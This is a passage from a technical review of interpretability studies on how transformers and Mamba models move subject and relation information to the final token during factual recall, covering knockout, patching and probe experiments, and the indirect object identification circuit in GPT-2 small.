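For the last step, Geva and colleagues projected the output of each attention sublayer at the final token onto the vocabulary, and counted an extraction event when the top token matched the model's prediction. They did the same for the MLPs, and repeated the attention measurement while blocking some of the final token's attention edges. The table gives the percentage of queries with an extraction event in at least one layer.

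| | GPT-2 XL | GPT-J |
|---|---|---|
| MLPs | 31.3 | 41 |
| Attention, nothing blocked | 68.2 | 76.7 |
| Attention, subject tokens blocked | 30.2 | 27.8 |
| Attention, only the final token's edge to itself blocked | 39.4 | 46.7 |
| Attention, last subject token and final token blocked | 32.8 | 40.3 |
| Attention, everything except those two blocked | 44.4 | 34.8 |

Attention ranks the answer first about twice as often as the MLPs do. This happens in the upper layers, where blocking the final token's attention to the subject also does the most damage. Blocking it removes more than half of these cases. In GPT-2, however, blocking only the final token's attention to itself removes almost as many, so the drop isn't specific to the subject.

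The last two rows test whether the last subject token and the final token together hold what extraction needs. In GPT-2, keeping only these two tokens open preserves more extraction than blocking them does, which supports the account. In GPT-J, blocking them preserves more. Keeping only these two open usually cuts off the attention sink too, which may explain part of the reversal, but the GPT-J result still supports the account less well than the GPT-2 result.

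To test whether the heads simply copy the top-ranked word in the subject's vector, the researchers checked the answer's rank in that vector at each extraction event. The mean rank was 999.5, compared with first place in the attention output, so the heads promote the answer past many other candidates. The typical rank may have been better, because a few very poor ranks can greatly increase the mean over a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens.

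Extraction also depends on enrichment of the subject's vectors. When Geva and colleagues replaced these vectors with early-layer versions in the input to later attention sublayers, the extraction rate fell by up to 50%. Doing the same to the other tokens' vectors reduced the rate less, which suggests that the relation tokens need little processing before the final token can use them.

For the MLP events in GPT-2, the researchers report that attention had already extracted the answer in 17.4% of examples and never extracted it in another 10.2%. They describe these as shares of the MLP cases, but the two numbers nearly add up to 31.3%, so they are probably shares of all queries. On either reading, in more than a fifth of the queries no attention or MLP sublayer ever ranked the answer first, even though the model went on to predict it. Extraction by a single sublayer can't fully explain those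 predictions.

### Associations in the weights of the heads

If a head adds "Apple" after reading "Beats Music", the link between the two could already be in the enriched vector or could be stored in the head's weights. Geva and colleagues checked the weights by applying a head's value-output map to the raw embedding of each subject token and projecting the result to the vocabulary. In 30.2% of the extraction events in GPT-2 and 39.3% in GPT-J, at least one head had the answer among its top ten tokens. In GPT-2, these mappings were spread over 150 heads, mostly in layers 24 to 45.

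One head maps "iPod" to "Apple", which looks like a stored fact. Another maps "van", from the name of Philippus van Limborch, to "Amsterdam", and a third maps "Sven" to "Swedish" and "oglu" to "Turkish". The last three mappings are guesses from the form of a name, as with Astrid Lindgren and Sweden, so the 30.2% includes both facts and name cues. The test is also an approximation, because in a real run the head reads the enriched vector rather than the raw embedding.

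These results complicate the usual view that MLPs store facts and attention moves them. *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* (Beckmann, 2026) still summarises recall in roughly that way, but acknowledges in a footnote that heads can recall facts through their value and output weights. *Understanding Contextual Recall in Transformers* (Vasudeva, Deora and colleagues, 2026) constructs an attention-only transformer that succeeds at factual recall in a simplified synthetic task, which shows that MLPs are not necessary in principle.

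### Passing the subject along

In the rival account, the MLPs at the final token perform the last step. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*, gave GPT-2 Medium, which has 24 layers, a prompt that named one country and its capital and then asked for the capital of Poland. They projected the final token's residual stream to the vocabulary layer by layer. "Poland" ranked first in layers 15 to 18 and "Warsaw" from layer 19 on, and the change came with the output of the layer 19 MLP. They describe the two stages as forming the argument of a function (the country) and then applying the function ("capital of").

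They then tested whether the MLP's output works outside its original prompt. They took the vector from the Poland prompt and put it in place of the MLP outputs in layers 18 to 23, while the model processed a meaningless sequence such as "table mug free China table mug free China table mug free". Nothing in this input mentions capitals. The vector moved the right capital from roughly 10th place to 3rd on average and put it first in 21.3% of cases. In about 37% of cases it had no real effect. (Function vectors, which carry a task in a similar way, come from attention heads.)

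The experiment shows that one fixed vector can help produce many different capitals. This also limits what the vector can be doing. Let $x$ be the residual stream at the final token, $v$ the fixed vector, and $u_B$ and $u_W$ the rows of the unembedding matrix for "Beijing" and "Warsaw". Leaving out the rescaling step, which doesn't change the order of the two scores, the gap between them after the addition is

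$$(u_B - u_W)\cdot(x+v) = (u_B - u_W)\cdot x + (u_B - u_W)\cdot v$$

The last term is the same in every prompt, so if the model answers "Beijing" for China and "Warsaw" for Poland, the difference must come from $x$. The vector can raise capitals above countries, but it can't determine which capital ranks highest. In the nonsense prompts, the right capital already ranked about 10th before the intervention, so the stream evidently held much of that information. Later heads could still respond differently to the vector in different prompts, but later MLPs couldn't, because the researchers had replaced them all.

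Lv, Chen and Zhang (2024), in *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models*, looked for the attention heads that bring the country to the final token. They ran GPT-2 Small, which has 12 layers, on prompts such as "As we all know, the capital of France is", built from 15 templates and 15 country-capital pairs. They replaced each head's output, one head at a time, with its average over all 225 prompts, which removes information about which country the prompt named. Replacing head 8 in layer 9 and head 0 in layer 10 affected the correct capital's score most.

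Both heads attend mainly to the country. The more they attend to it, the more their output points towards the country's name, with correlations of 0.77 and 0.90. This looks like subject passing, but the layer 9 head also supplies some of the answer. When Lv and colleagues applied its value-output map to the country's vector and projected the result, correct capitals appeared among the top five tokens. Some capitals appeared even when they used the country's raw embedding. They call this a partial application of the function.

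The capital first overtakes the country after the MLP in layer 10. Projected on its own, this MLP's output gave both words a probability of about zero, so a direct reading would have missed its role. Lv and colleagues therefore approximated the output $m$ of each MLP as

$$\tilde m = b + w_r\, r + \sum_h w_h\, a_h$$

where $a_h$ is the output of head $h$ in the same layer, $r$ is the residual stream at the start of the layer, and the $w$ terms are single numbers. The vector $b$ and all these numbers stay the same for every prompt. In layer 10, they projected $b$ onto the plane spanned by the unembedding vectors of the country and the capital. The result pointed almost exactly from the country to the capital, with a cosine similarity of 0.946. The corresponding figure for the MLP's full output was only 0.361.

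Replacing the MLP outputs in every layer with the approximation barely changed the average score of the right capital (13.08 versus 13.15). The approximation can only rescale what is already there and add a constant, so it cannot store which capital belongs to which country. The result therefore counts against the idea that MLPs at the final token look up each answer, although the paper presents it as support for the idea that they apply a function. However, 15 pairs is a very small sample, and the average could hide failures for particular countries.

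Lv and colleagues also found that attention can make the correct answer less likely. Most heads in the last layer attend to the first position and copy frequent tokens such as "and" or "a" to the final token, which takes probability away from the capital. Blocking this transfer and subtracting the last MLP's constant vector raised the capital's probability in GPT-2 Small from 5.53% to 25.93%. An attention sink can therefore pass information to the final token that is unrelated to the question.

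### Adding up partial evidence

Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up The Facts*, argue that no single component needs to find the answer. In their example, "The Colosseum is in the country of", some components raise the scores of anything connected with the Colosseum, and others raise the scores of all countries. Only "Italy" belongs to both groups, so both sets of components raise its score. The following example adds up invented scores for three candidates.

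| | Italy | Rome | Spain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added because of the subject | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Added because of the relation | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Total score | 6 | 3 | 3 |

A softmax over the three words gives "Italy" and "Rome" 49% each when it uses only the subject's scores, but gives "Italy" 91% when it uses the totals. Because the softmax exaggerates differences in score, the right answer loses little probability when the model also raises the scores of wrong candidates.

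To test this in Pythia-2.8B, Chughtai and colleagues split each head's contribution by source token and calculated how much each part raised the score of the right answer. They call a head a subject head if the subject tokens contribute more than ten times as much as the relation tokens, and a relation head if the reverse is true. Heads in between are called mixed heads.

Subject heads add the same attributes whatever the question is. For the prompt "Michael Jordan is from the country of", a subject head still raises the score of "basketball" considerably. Relation heads raise the scores of many cities when the prompt asks for a capital, largely regardless of the country. Patching the strongest relation heads didn't lower performance on average, which Chughtai and colleagues take as evidence that these heads don't depend on the subject. Their preliminary results suggest that this independence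 is weaker in larger models.

Mixed heads draw on both subject and relation tokens, and the contribution from the relation tokens often favours the right answer over others of the same type. A relation token can do this only if it has already received information about the subject, so in these cases some of the subject information reaches the final token through the relation tokens. Chughtai and colleagues warn that splitting a head's contribution by source token could mislead in longer prompts, because intermediate tokens may store information from other tokens.

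The MLPs at the final token raised the scores of many answers of the right type without favouring the correct one, and they raised much the same answers whatever the subject. But the dataset was small and hand-written, and Chughtai and colleagues counted the model as correct if the right answer was among its top ten tokens, though it usually came first.

### Which results separate the accounts

| Account | What heads add at the final token | Role of MLPs at the final token | Same subject, different question |
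|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction | The answer | Secondary | Heads add a different attribute |
| Subject passing | The subject | They turn the subject into the answer | Heads add the same subject |
| Additive | Overlapping sets of candidates | They raise all answers of the right type | Subject heads add the same attributes, relevant or not |

The findings of Geva and colleagues are compatible with those of Merullo and colleagues, though they seem to conflict. Geva and colleagues projected what one attention sublayer adds, whereas Merullo and colleagues projected the whole residual stream. "Poland" can still rank first in the stream while a head is adding "Warsaw" to it. Merullo and colleagues say it is unclear how the two mechanisms interact. An extraction event is also compatible with the additive account, since the sum of all heads in a layer can rank the answer first even if no single head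 does.

Removing MLPs doesn't show which of the three accounts is right either. Merullo and colleagues removed 24 MLP sublayers from the 176-billion-parameter model BLOOM in a task about the colours of objects. Accuracy fell by 17% when the answer appeared in the prompt, and by 73%, to 1%, when the model had to capitalise a word from the prompt. This shows that the model needs its upper MLPs to change a word but can mostly copy without them. But MLPs have a role in all three accounts, so all three predict that removing them will lower accuracy when the answer isn't in the prompt.

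The unwanted "basketball" is more informative, because heads that extracted only the requested information shouldn't add a sport when the question is about a country. A weaker form of the extraction account could still be right, since the relation can affect how strongly a subject head attends to the subject, and therefore how much the head adds.

The decisive test of subject passing is whether MLPs at the final token favour the right answer over other answers of the same type. The MLPs in Pythia don't do this, and the fixed vectors in the two GPT-2 studies can't. Both findings are consistent with MLPs moving the prediction from countries to capitals after the heads, or earlier components, have supplied the information that distinguishes Paris from Warsaw. However, Lv and colleagues caution that direct projection can miss an MLP's effect, and Chughtai and colleagues relied on a measure of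 that kind.

The additive account fits this evidence best, and it allows for heads that deliver the answer outright for some facts. It is less certain for relations that haven't been tested. Merullo and colleagues found their mechanism only in one-to-one relations, such as countries and capitals, and not in relations where many subjects share an answer. Many facts in CounterFact, such as a person's native language, are of the second kind.

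### Can a probe find the relation in what heads add?

If some heads are relation heads, part of what attention adds at the final token should identify the relation. Popovič and Färber (2026), in *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, looked for this information with linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's internal vectors. They probed four instruction-tuned models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, three from the Llama 3 family and one from Qwen3.

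Each prompt showed a sentence with two names blanked out and asked the model to fill them in. Popovič and Färber recorded the head contributions at the last token before the second name. They trained the probe on five labelled examples of each of five relations, such as "child" or "crosses", then tested whether it could identify the correct relation. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time.

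When the probes were given the separate contributions of all heads, they reached 89.7% to 91.1% accuracy, depending on the model. When they were given only the part of each head's contribution that came from the last token of the first name, usually the subject, accuracy dropped to between 64.6% and 65.3%. Most of the information the probes need therefore comes from other tokens, which fits the idea that the relation reaches the final token separately from the subject. Probes limited to the subject's token still do much better than chance, perhaps because the type of subject narrows down the relation, or because the token's representation already contains information from the words that express the relation.

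Popovič and Färber point out that these percentages measure the probe's performance, not the model's computation. The probe has its own weights, which are fitted to relation labels and which the model never uses. An accuracy of 90% shows that the head contributions contain information about the relation, but only an intervention could show whether the model relies on it.

The task was also fairly easy. With 16 relations to choose from and sentences that put either the subject or the object first, the average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, ranged from 66.8% to 72.1%. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, F1 was 99.2% for the constellation a star belongs to but only 39.8% for "part of". Relations with many possible objects tended to be harder. Only 5.3% to 7.7% of the probes' errors strongly followed telltale words, which suggests that the probes weren't simply picking up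 such words.

### Attention and factual errors

Most of these studies selected prompts that the model completes correctly. Yuksekgonul, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2023), in *Attention Satisfies*, instead compared right and wrong answers in the three sizes of Llama 2, from 7 to 70 billion parameters. They treat a factual question as a set of constraints that the answer must satisfy. In "Tell me the year the basketball player Kobe Bryant was born in", the constraint tokens are the player's name. Their ten datasets contain over 40,000 prompts, some of which combine two constraints, such as a request for books by a given author from a given period.

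In one study, models were more accurate when the constraint tokens contributed a longer vector to the final token through attention. On questions that only the larger of two models answered correctly, the larger model tended to attend more strongly to the constraint than the smaller one did.

They then trained SAT Probe, a logistic regression that predicts errors from the attention weights on the constraint tokens in all layers and heads. It predicted errors about as well as the probability the model assigned to its own answer, or slightly worse on questions with one constraint. Combining the two usually gave the best predictions because they made different mistakes. In some cases, the model was confident and wrong while attending very little to the constraint. For the two smaller models, using attention from only the first part of the network made it possible to stop many failing runs early,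 saving about half of the running time on failures in most datasets.

Weak attention may be associated with errors without causing them. Models answer better about famous people, and Yuksekgonul and colleagues could predict a player's popularity from the attention weights, with a rank correlation of at least 0.65. If a name is little known, the MLPs may add little information to the subject's vector, which would then attract little attention and lack the right year. SAT Probe predicted errors better than popularity alone, as measured by the number of Wikipedia-related links, so attention isn't merely a proxy for that measure.

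The models also sometimes attended strongly to the constraint and still answered wrongly. On the enrichment account, this could happen if a head reads the right token but that token's representation doesn't contain the birth year. To test whether weak attention causes errors, researchers would have to change the attention and see whether the answers improve, which Yuksekgonul and colleagues suggest as future work.

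## Factual recall in newer models, other languages and Mamba

The experiments on GPT-2 and GPT-J suggested that the final token first receives information about the relation and then, in the middle-upper layers, information from the last subject token. Both models date from 2021 or earlier, and the prompts were in English. Researchers have since run similar tests on newer transformers, on prompts in other languages, and on Mamba, a type of language model without attention sublayers. Nearly all of these tests support the claim about the subject, but results for the relation are more mixed.

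### The order of arrival in newer transformers

In *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow*, Endy, Grosbard and colleagues (2025) mainly studied Mamba but also repeated the original knockouts on three Llama 3 and two Mistral models. As in GPT-2, the final token depended on direct attention to the subject in the late-intermediate layers. Blocking attention to the first token also hurt nearly all of these models, most of all in the last layers, which again points to the attention sink.

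*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) reports a matching pattern in Llama-3-8B without intervening on the model. In the middle layers, the subject tokens add a vector with a large norm to the final token both when the model answers correctly and when it gives a wrong answer based on its associations with the subject.

*Relation Before Entity* (Agarwal, 2026) tested the order in which the relation and the subject reach the final token by patching that token's vector from one prompt into another. For example, the receiving prompt asks for the capital of France and the donor prompt asks for the language of France. If the model's answer switches from "Paris" to "French", the patched vector controls the relation. To test the subject, the donor prompt asks for the capital of Japan instead, and the patch succeeds if the model answers "Tokyo". Agarwal tested every second layer and recorded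 where the success rate first exceeded 40% for two tested layers in a row.

| Model | Number of layers | Relation takes effect | Subject takes effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 28 | 6 | 18 |
| Llama-3-8B | 32 | 10 | 20 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 36 | 16 | 32 |
| Phi-2 | 32 | 14 | 24 |

The patch could also have produced "French" by copying the donor's answer. Agarwal therefore used donor prompts about the language of a different country, such as Japan. At the best layer for each model, 79% to 86% of patches produced the equivalent of "French", and at most 11% produced the donor's answer, such as "Japanese". The gap varies with the threshold (at 50%, it shrinks from 12 layers to 4 in Llama-3.2-3B), but the relation came first at every threshold from 20% to 50%.

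The subject's information is present long before it takes effect at the final token. When Agarwal patched the subject's own token in the early and middle layers, the answer changed in 90% to 100% of cases, compared with only about 2.4% for the final token. In the late layers the pattern reversed. The two success rates cross near the layer where the table shows the subject taking effect, as expected if the information moves at that point.

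In "The capital of France is", there is no token between the subject and the final token, so information cannot be relayed through one. The result may not hold for prompts with more words after the subject. The eight kinds of prompt also included past tenses and plurals, which are not facts about the world.

### When the answer depends on a date

Some questions need a year as well as a subject and a relation. Niwa, Kaneko and Inui (2026), in *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall*, used prompts such as "In 2010, Cristiano Ronaldo played for", each preceded by five completed examples. In Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B, Ministral-8B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, they stopped the subject, the relation words or the final token from attending to the year.

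Blocking the subject's attention to the year in the early-to-middle layers hurt the prediction, as did blocking the final token's attention to the year from the middle layers onward. Blocking the relation words made little difference. The year therefore reaches the final token both directly and through the subject. Niwa and colleagues found that the two routes' effects are additive and that both contribute on most questions.

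They also took the vector at the last subject token from a run with one year and patched it into a run with another. This raised the score of Ronaldo's club in the first year, lowered the score of his club in the second, and left the scores of his other clubs almost unchanged. A general "2010" vector, estimated from other subjects, had at most about a quarter of this effect. The vector at "Ronaldo" seems to hold information about his career in the year given in the prompt.

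This adds to the GPT-2 account, in which the subject's vector often could not depend on the question because the subject came first. But Niwa and colleagues always put the year at the start of the prompt. If it came after the subject, as in "Cristiano Ronaldo in 2010 played for", the causal mask would stop information about the year from reaching the final token through the subject.

### Two tests of Qwen's early attention

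Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, studied an earlier step, how models build the subject's vector. They tested 17 models, each on 100 CounterFact sentences that it completes correctly. Because they intervened only at the last subject token, their results can't show how information moves from there to the final token.

The first test was ordinary causal tracing. In GPT-2 XL and LLaMA-3.2-1B, restoring early MLP outputs had the largest effect, as Meng and colleagues had found. In Qwen-2.5-1.5B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, restoring early attention outputs also had a large effect. Two further tests of that attention gave different results.

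The severing test, which follows Meng and colleagues, restores a clean state at the last token of the noisy subject while freezing the attention or MLP outputs there at their noisy values. Choe and colleagues severed the layers where the tracing effect was most concentrated. The table gives the share of the effect lost, rounded to whole percentages.

| Model | MLP severed | Attention severed |
|---|---|---|
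| GPT-2 XL | 70% | 31% |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 89% | 11% |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 84% | 8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 84% | 0% |

Early attention barely matters in the Qwen-based models by this test, but the factual-prediction test uses a clean prompt. Choe and colleagues zeroed the attention or MLP outputs at the last subject token in five consecutive layers, then measured a looser version of the attributes rate that also counts tokens close in meaning to the words from Wikipedia. Zeroing early attention substantially lowered this rate in the two Qwen-based models, whereas in GPT-2 XL and LLaMA-3.2-1B the early MLPs mattered most.

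Choe and colleagues trust the factual-prediction test more. They argue that severing understates the role of attention because information can take other attention paths when one is cut, whereas an MLP works on a single token and has no alternative path. This is plausible, but the tests differ in other ways. Severing leaves a noisy output in place, while the factual-prediction test removes five outputs entirely, so some of the drop it shows could be general damage. Severing also tracks the probability of the right answer, while the factual-prediction test counts loosely related words.

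Severing an MLP removes 84% of the effect in Qwen, which should not happen if the model's facts are mainly in early attention. It is safer to conclude that Qwen depends on both sublayers at the subject, which agrees with the tracing results for the larger Qwen models.

To check whether early attention only joins the pieces of a long name, Choe and colleagues repeated the tracing with 100 single-token subjects. The difference between Qwen and the GPT models remained. They attribute it to architecture but could not find the responsible feature. None of MLP width, number of heads, attention type or vocabulary size separates the groups. There are also exceptions within families. In the factual-prediction test, LLaMA-3.2-3B depended on early attention while LLaMA-3.1-8B did not, and the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 gave inconsistent results.

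All of this is compatible with a late transfer to the final token. In Agarwal's tests, Qwen2.5-3B showed the same order as the other models, with the largest gap between relation and subject.

### Knockout in other languages

Fierro, Foroutan and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?*, tested three multilingual models on prompts in languages including Spanish, Turkish, Russian and Arabic, and kept only facts that the model recalled correctly. XGLM (7.5 billion parameters) and EuroLLM (9 billion) have the same general design as GPT-2. In mT5 (3.7 billion), an encoder turns the whole prompt into vectors, and a decoder reads them through a separate sublayer called cross-attention to produce the answer. The researchers therefore blocked the final token's cross-attention in mT5 and its ordinary attention in the other two models. Each block covered about 18%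 of the layers.

Blocking the subject did the most damage in the later layers of all three models, and the curves were fairly similar across languages. The results for the other tokens fit the GPT-2 pattern less well. In XGLM, blocking them did the most damage in early layers but still did some through the final layers. In EuroLLM and mT5, the damage peaked once in early layers and again in late ones. Fierro and colleagues conclude that these knockouts alone can't show which path the relation takes, since the blocked tokens may carry other information.

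They therefore patched the final token's vector from an English prompt into a prompt in another language. For example, they paired "France's capital is" with "El idioma oficial de Francia es", which is Spanish for "The official language of France is". When the patched vector came from the middle layers, XGLM and EuroLLM often output the capital, but in the language of the receiving prompt. In those layers, the vector evidently carried the relation but not yet the output language.

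In another pair, the receiving prompt asked in Spanish for the capital of Germany. At somewhat later layers, patching in the vector from the English prompt about France could yield "Berlin" in its English spelling. By then the vector carried the relation and the language, but not yet the answer. In mT5, the relation and the language arrived at about the same layers. Fierro and colleagues suggest that the mT5 decoder does not need to read them in stages, because the encoder's vectors are complete from the start.

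The multilingual models XGLM and EuroLLM also differ from GPT-2 in that late MLPs often ranked the answer highest before any attention sublayer did, although attention still dominated for English prompts.

### Where multilingual recall fails

In *Paths Not Taken*, Lu, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) compared English prompts with Chinese, Japanese, Korean, French and Spanish ones in Llama-3.2-3B. Their 2,862 prompts covered ten relations, such as a country's currency or a musician's instrument. They blocked the final token's attention to the subject, or to hand-picked relation words such as "currency", in windows of six layers. Blocking impaired recall in layers 10 to 20 for both English and non-English prompts.

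Yet the model answered only 21.3% of the non-English prompts correctly. A knockout can't explain the difference, because it measures a relative loss. A drop in the probability of the right answer from 0.8 to 0.4 gives the same result as a drop from 0.02 to 0.01. The transfer can therefore happen in the usual layers and still carry too little information for the model to answer correctly.

Lu and colleagues looked for where recall failed by projecting the final token's state to the vocabulary. At layer 16, a word for the relation ranked first in 43.30% of English prompts but in only 32.65% of prompts in other languages. By layer 21, the English answer often ranked first even when the prompt was in another language, and later layers translated it into the prompt's language. In 78.3% of the failed prompts, the correct English answer did not rank first at layer 21. In the other 21.7%, it ranked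 first, but the model did not produce the correct word in the target language.

Lu and colleagues tested whether the heads behind English recall also contribute to recall in other languages by removing the five most important heads for each relation. Accuracy dropped on non-English prompts that the model had answered correctly, but little changed on prompts it had got wrong, so these heads apparently contribute little when recall fails.

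A lack of vocabulary is only part of the reason for the late failures. The model got 56.1% of the answers right when asked directly to translate them. Lu and colleagues took the average difference between the final-token vectors for translation and recall prompts and added it at layer 21. Among cases with the right English answer, this raised the share that ended with the right word in the target language from 39.56% to 67.74%. Another vector, taken from prompts with five solved examples and added at layer 3, made the relation word and the English answer appear more often. Using both vectors raised accuracy by 19 points on average.

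These results support the account of recall through English, but that account doesn't explain every correct answer. By the study's counts, 123 of the 508 correct non-English answers, about a quarter, came from runs in which the English answer did not rank first at layer 21.

### How Mamba moves information between tokens

Mamba is a state-space model. Instead of letting each token look back at all earlier ones, every layer maintains a running state of fixed size and updates it as it goes through the prompt. In simplified form, with $u_t$ as the input at token $t$, $z_t$ as the state and $y_t$ as the output,

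$$z_t = A_t z_{t-1} + B_t u_t, \qquad y_t = C_t z_t$$

$A_t$ determines how much of the old state remains, $B_t$ what the current token writes into it, and $C_t$ what the token reads out. All three can depend on the current token. If we substitute the first equation into itself repeatedly, the output at token $i$ becomes a sum over that token and all earlier ones:

$$y_i = \sum_{j \le i} C_i\,(A_i A_{i-1} \cdots A_{j+1})\,B_j u_j$$

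The factor multiplying $u_j$ acts as an attention weight. If a feature of the state keeps 90% of its value at each step, a token five places back retains 59% of its original contribution to that feature. If the feature keeps only 10%, the token contributes almost nothing. Unlike softmax weights, these factors don't have to sum to 1, so removing one term leaves the others in that layer unchanged. Knockout in Mamba therefore avoids the amplification that complicates the GPT-2 results.

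Before the state update, a short convolution mixes each token's input with those of its neighbours and applies a nonlinear function. The input at the token after "Needle" may therefore already contain information from "Needle". Sen Sharma, Atkinson and Bau (2024), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba*, judged that this made it hard to cut a single link between two tokens.

They instead replaced a token's input to the convolution and state update with an average over 10,000 tokens of Wikipedia text. This stops information specific to that token from reaching any later token. They did this in windows of ten layers in Mamba-2.8b, which has 64 layers, and tested it on 700 facts from six relations.

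Blocking the non-subject tokens in the early-middle layers reduced the probability of the answer by up to 50%. Blocking the subject tokens reduced it in two ranges of layers. The researchers expected the early drop, since the model has to combine the pieces of the name. The second drop, at layers 43 to 48, suggested that the subject's information moves onward there, at about the same relative depth as in GPT-2 XL.

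Sen Sharma and colleagues caution that this experiment can't establish a special role for the final token. The block also changes every token in between, so the drop at layers 43 to 48 could come from disrupting information relayed through those tokens. Their causal tracing is evidence for a transfer to the final token. Up to about layer 46, restoring the last subject token's state helped recover the answer, while restoring the final token's state had almost no effect. After that, restoring the final token's state recovered the answer completely.

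### Blocking only the final token

Endy and colleagues cut the link from a chosen source token to the final token by setting the source token's factor in the sum above to zero when $i$ is the final token. They left what other tokens receive unchanged. They did this in nine consecutive layers of Mamba-1, Mamba-2 and Falcon-Mamba, on 672 CounterFact prompts that these models and GPT-2 all complete correctly. The cut is imperfect because the convolution can still leak information between neighbouring tokens.

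Blocking the subject in the late-intermediate layers reduced the probability of the answer in every model. Other tokens could still receive information from the subject in those layers, so this result resolves much of the uncertainty that Sen Sharma and colleagues left.

The other tokens behaved differently from those in GPT-2. Blocking the first token had little effect in Mamba, as expected, because Mamba has no softmax that must put spare weight somewhere. The relation tokens mattered in later layers, whereas in GPT-2 they matter most in very early ones. The 2024 study found a drop in early-middle layers, but it blocked the relation words from all later tokens. The words may exchange information among themselves early and pass it to the final token late, which would explain both results. If so, the rule that the relation arrives before the subject doesn't hold in Mamba.

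When Endy and colleagues blocked the final token from reading its own input in the last nine layers of Mamba-1, the probability of the right answer rose to almost 1, however low it had been before. The late effects of the relation tokens in Mamba-1 include a similar rise. The result for the final token remains unexplained, but removing a link can evidently change a prediction in ways that have little to do with missing facts.

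Endy and colleagues also divided the features of the state by how slowly they fade. Blocking only the slowest-fading third between the subject and the final token hurt recall about as much as blocking all of them, while blocking the fastest-fading third had almost no effect. This makes sense if the information has to persist across several tokens before it reaches the final one.

### Does attention explain the pattern?

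A transformer has to use attention to move the subject's information, but this doesn't explain why the information moves late or from the last subject token. Mamba behaves in much the same way without softmax attention. Sen Sharma and colleagues suggest that the cause is the task of predicting what comes next while reading from left to right. A model can't recognise the subject's whole name until it reaches the end of it, so that is a useful place to start recalling facts.

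The results from mT5 fit this idea. Its encoder attends to tokens in both directions, so even the first token of a name can draw on the rest. Fierro and colleagues found that restoring the first subject token in mT5 helped almost as much as restoring the last.

Mamba is only a partly independent comparison, though, because its layers also add up contributions from earlier tokens, scaled by factors that depend on the tokens. Mamba-2 can be written as a form of attention without the softmax. The comparison therefore counts against explanations that rely on the softmax, but not against more general ones based on selective reading of earlier tokens.

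The two mechanisms may differ in capability even when their knockout curves are similar. *Beyond State Capacity* (2026) found that Mamba can fail to pick out information from its prompt even when its state size is not the limit. *Some Attention is All You Need for Retrieval* (Michalak and Abreu, 2025) removed attention from RecurrentGemma and Jamba, which combine attention with recurrent or state-space layers. Accuracy at retrieving information from the prompt fell to 0%, and the remaining layers did not compensate.

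That task uses information in the prompt, but *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) also tested recall of stored knowledge in such hybrids. Strengthening task signals in the attention heads at the final token improved recall a lot, while doing the same in the Mamba part helped only slightly. A model without attention can learn to transfer information from the subject in its later layers, but a hybrid seems to rely mainly on attention for this.

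## Copying a name from the prompt

Unlike in factual recall, when the answer is already in the prompt, the model only has to find the right word and copy it to the final token's output. Researchers have traced this process to individual attention heads. The best-known example is indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 heads. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied this task in *Interpretability in the Wild*, using prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the expected next word is "Mary".

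The prompts came from 15 templates filled with random names, places and objects. The main measure was the logit difference, which is the right name's score minus the wrong name's. It averaged 3.56 across 100,000 prompts, and the right name outscored the wrong one 99.3% of the time. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of only 79.7% for the same model on a different set of prompts. The scoring may explain part of the gap, since a model can score the right name above the wrong one and still rank some other word first.

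A model can solve the task by listing the names, discarding any that occurs twice, and outputting the one that remains. Wang and colleagues identified 26 attention heads that they believe carry out this procedure.

### From the repeated name to the other one

The first group of heads detects the repetition at the second "John". Duplicate token heads, mostly in layers 0 and 3, attend from there to the first "John". Other heads get the same information through "went", the token after the first "John". Previous token heads in layers 2 and 4 copy information about "John" to "went", and induction heads in layers 5 and 6 then attend from the second "John" to "went". Induction heads normally find the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict that it will follow again. Here their output instead indicates that "John" is a repeat and gives the position of its first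 occurrence.

Next, four S-inhibition heads (S for subject) in layers 7 and 8 bring this signal to the final token, "to". They give the second "John" an average attention weight of 0.51. Their output changes the queries of later heads at "to", so those heads attend less to "John".

The signal could be the name itself or its position. To separate the two, Wang and colleagues replaced the output of the S-inhibition heads with the output the same heads produce on altered prompts. The table gives the resulting logit difference.

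| Name in the signal | Correct position | Positions of "Mary" and "John" swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Random | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| "Mary" and "John" swapped | 1.77 | −3.16 |

The formula $2.31\,s_{pos} + 0.99\,s_{name}$ fits these numbers fairly well, where each $s$ is 1 for a correct signal and −1 for a swapped one, and $s_{name}$ is 0 for a random name. Position therefore matters more than twice as much as the name. The position seems to be relative, because signals from prompts with extra words at the beginning worked just as well.

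Finally, three name mover heads in layers 9 and 10 attend from "to" to "Mary", with an average weight of 0.59, and copy the name. To test whether these heads copy other names too, Wang and colleagues applied each head's value-output map to the vectors of many names and projected the results to the vocabulary. The name was among the top five tokens in more than 95% of cases, compared with less than 20% for an average head. Two negative name mover heads, in layers 10 and 11, also attend to "Mary" but lower its score. The researchers speculate that these heads keep the model from being too confident when it is wrong.

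"Mary" therefore reaches the final token directly, while the information about "John" first passes through the second "John". That information affects the answer by changing which tokens the name mover heads attend to.

One of the three name movers is head 0 in layer 10. Lv and colleagues list a head with the same layer and head numbers as one of the two that bring the country's name to the final token when GPT-2 small recalls a capital. If both studies number the layers from zero, the same head copies names in both tasks, which fits the subject-passing account of recall.

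### How path patching isolates one route

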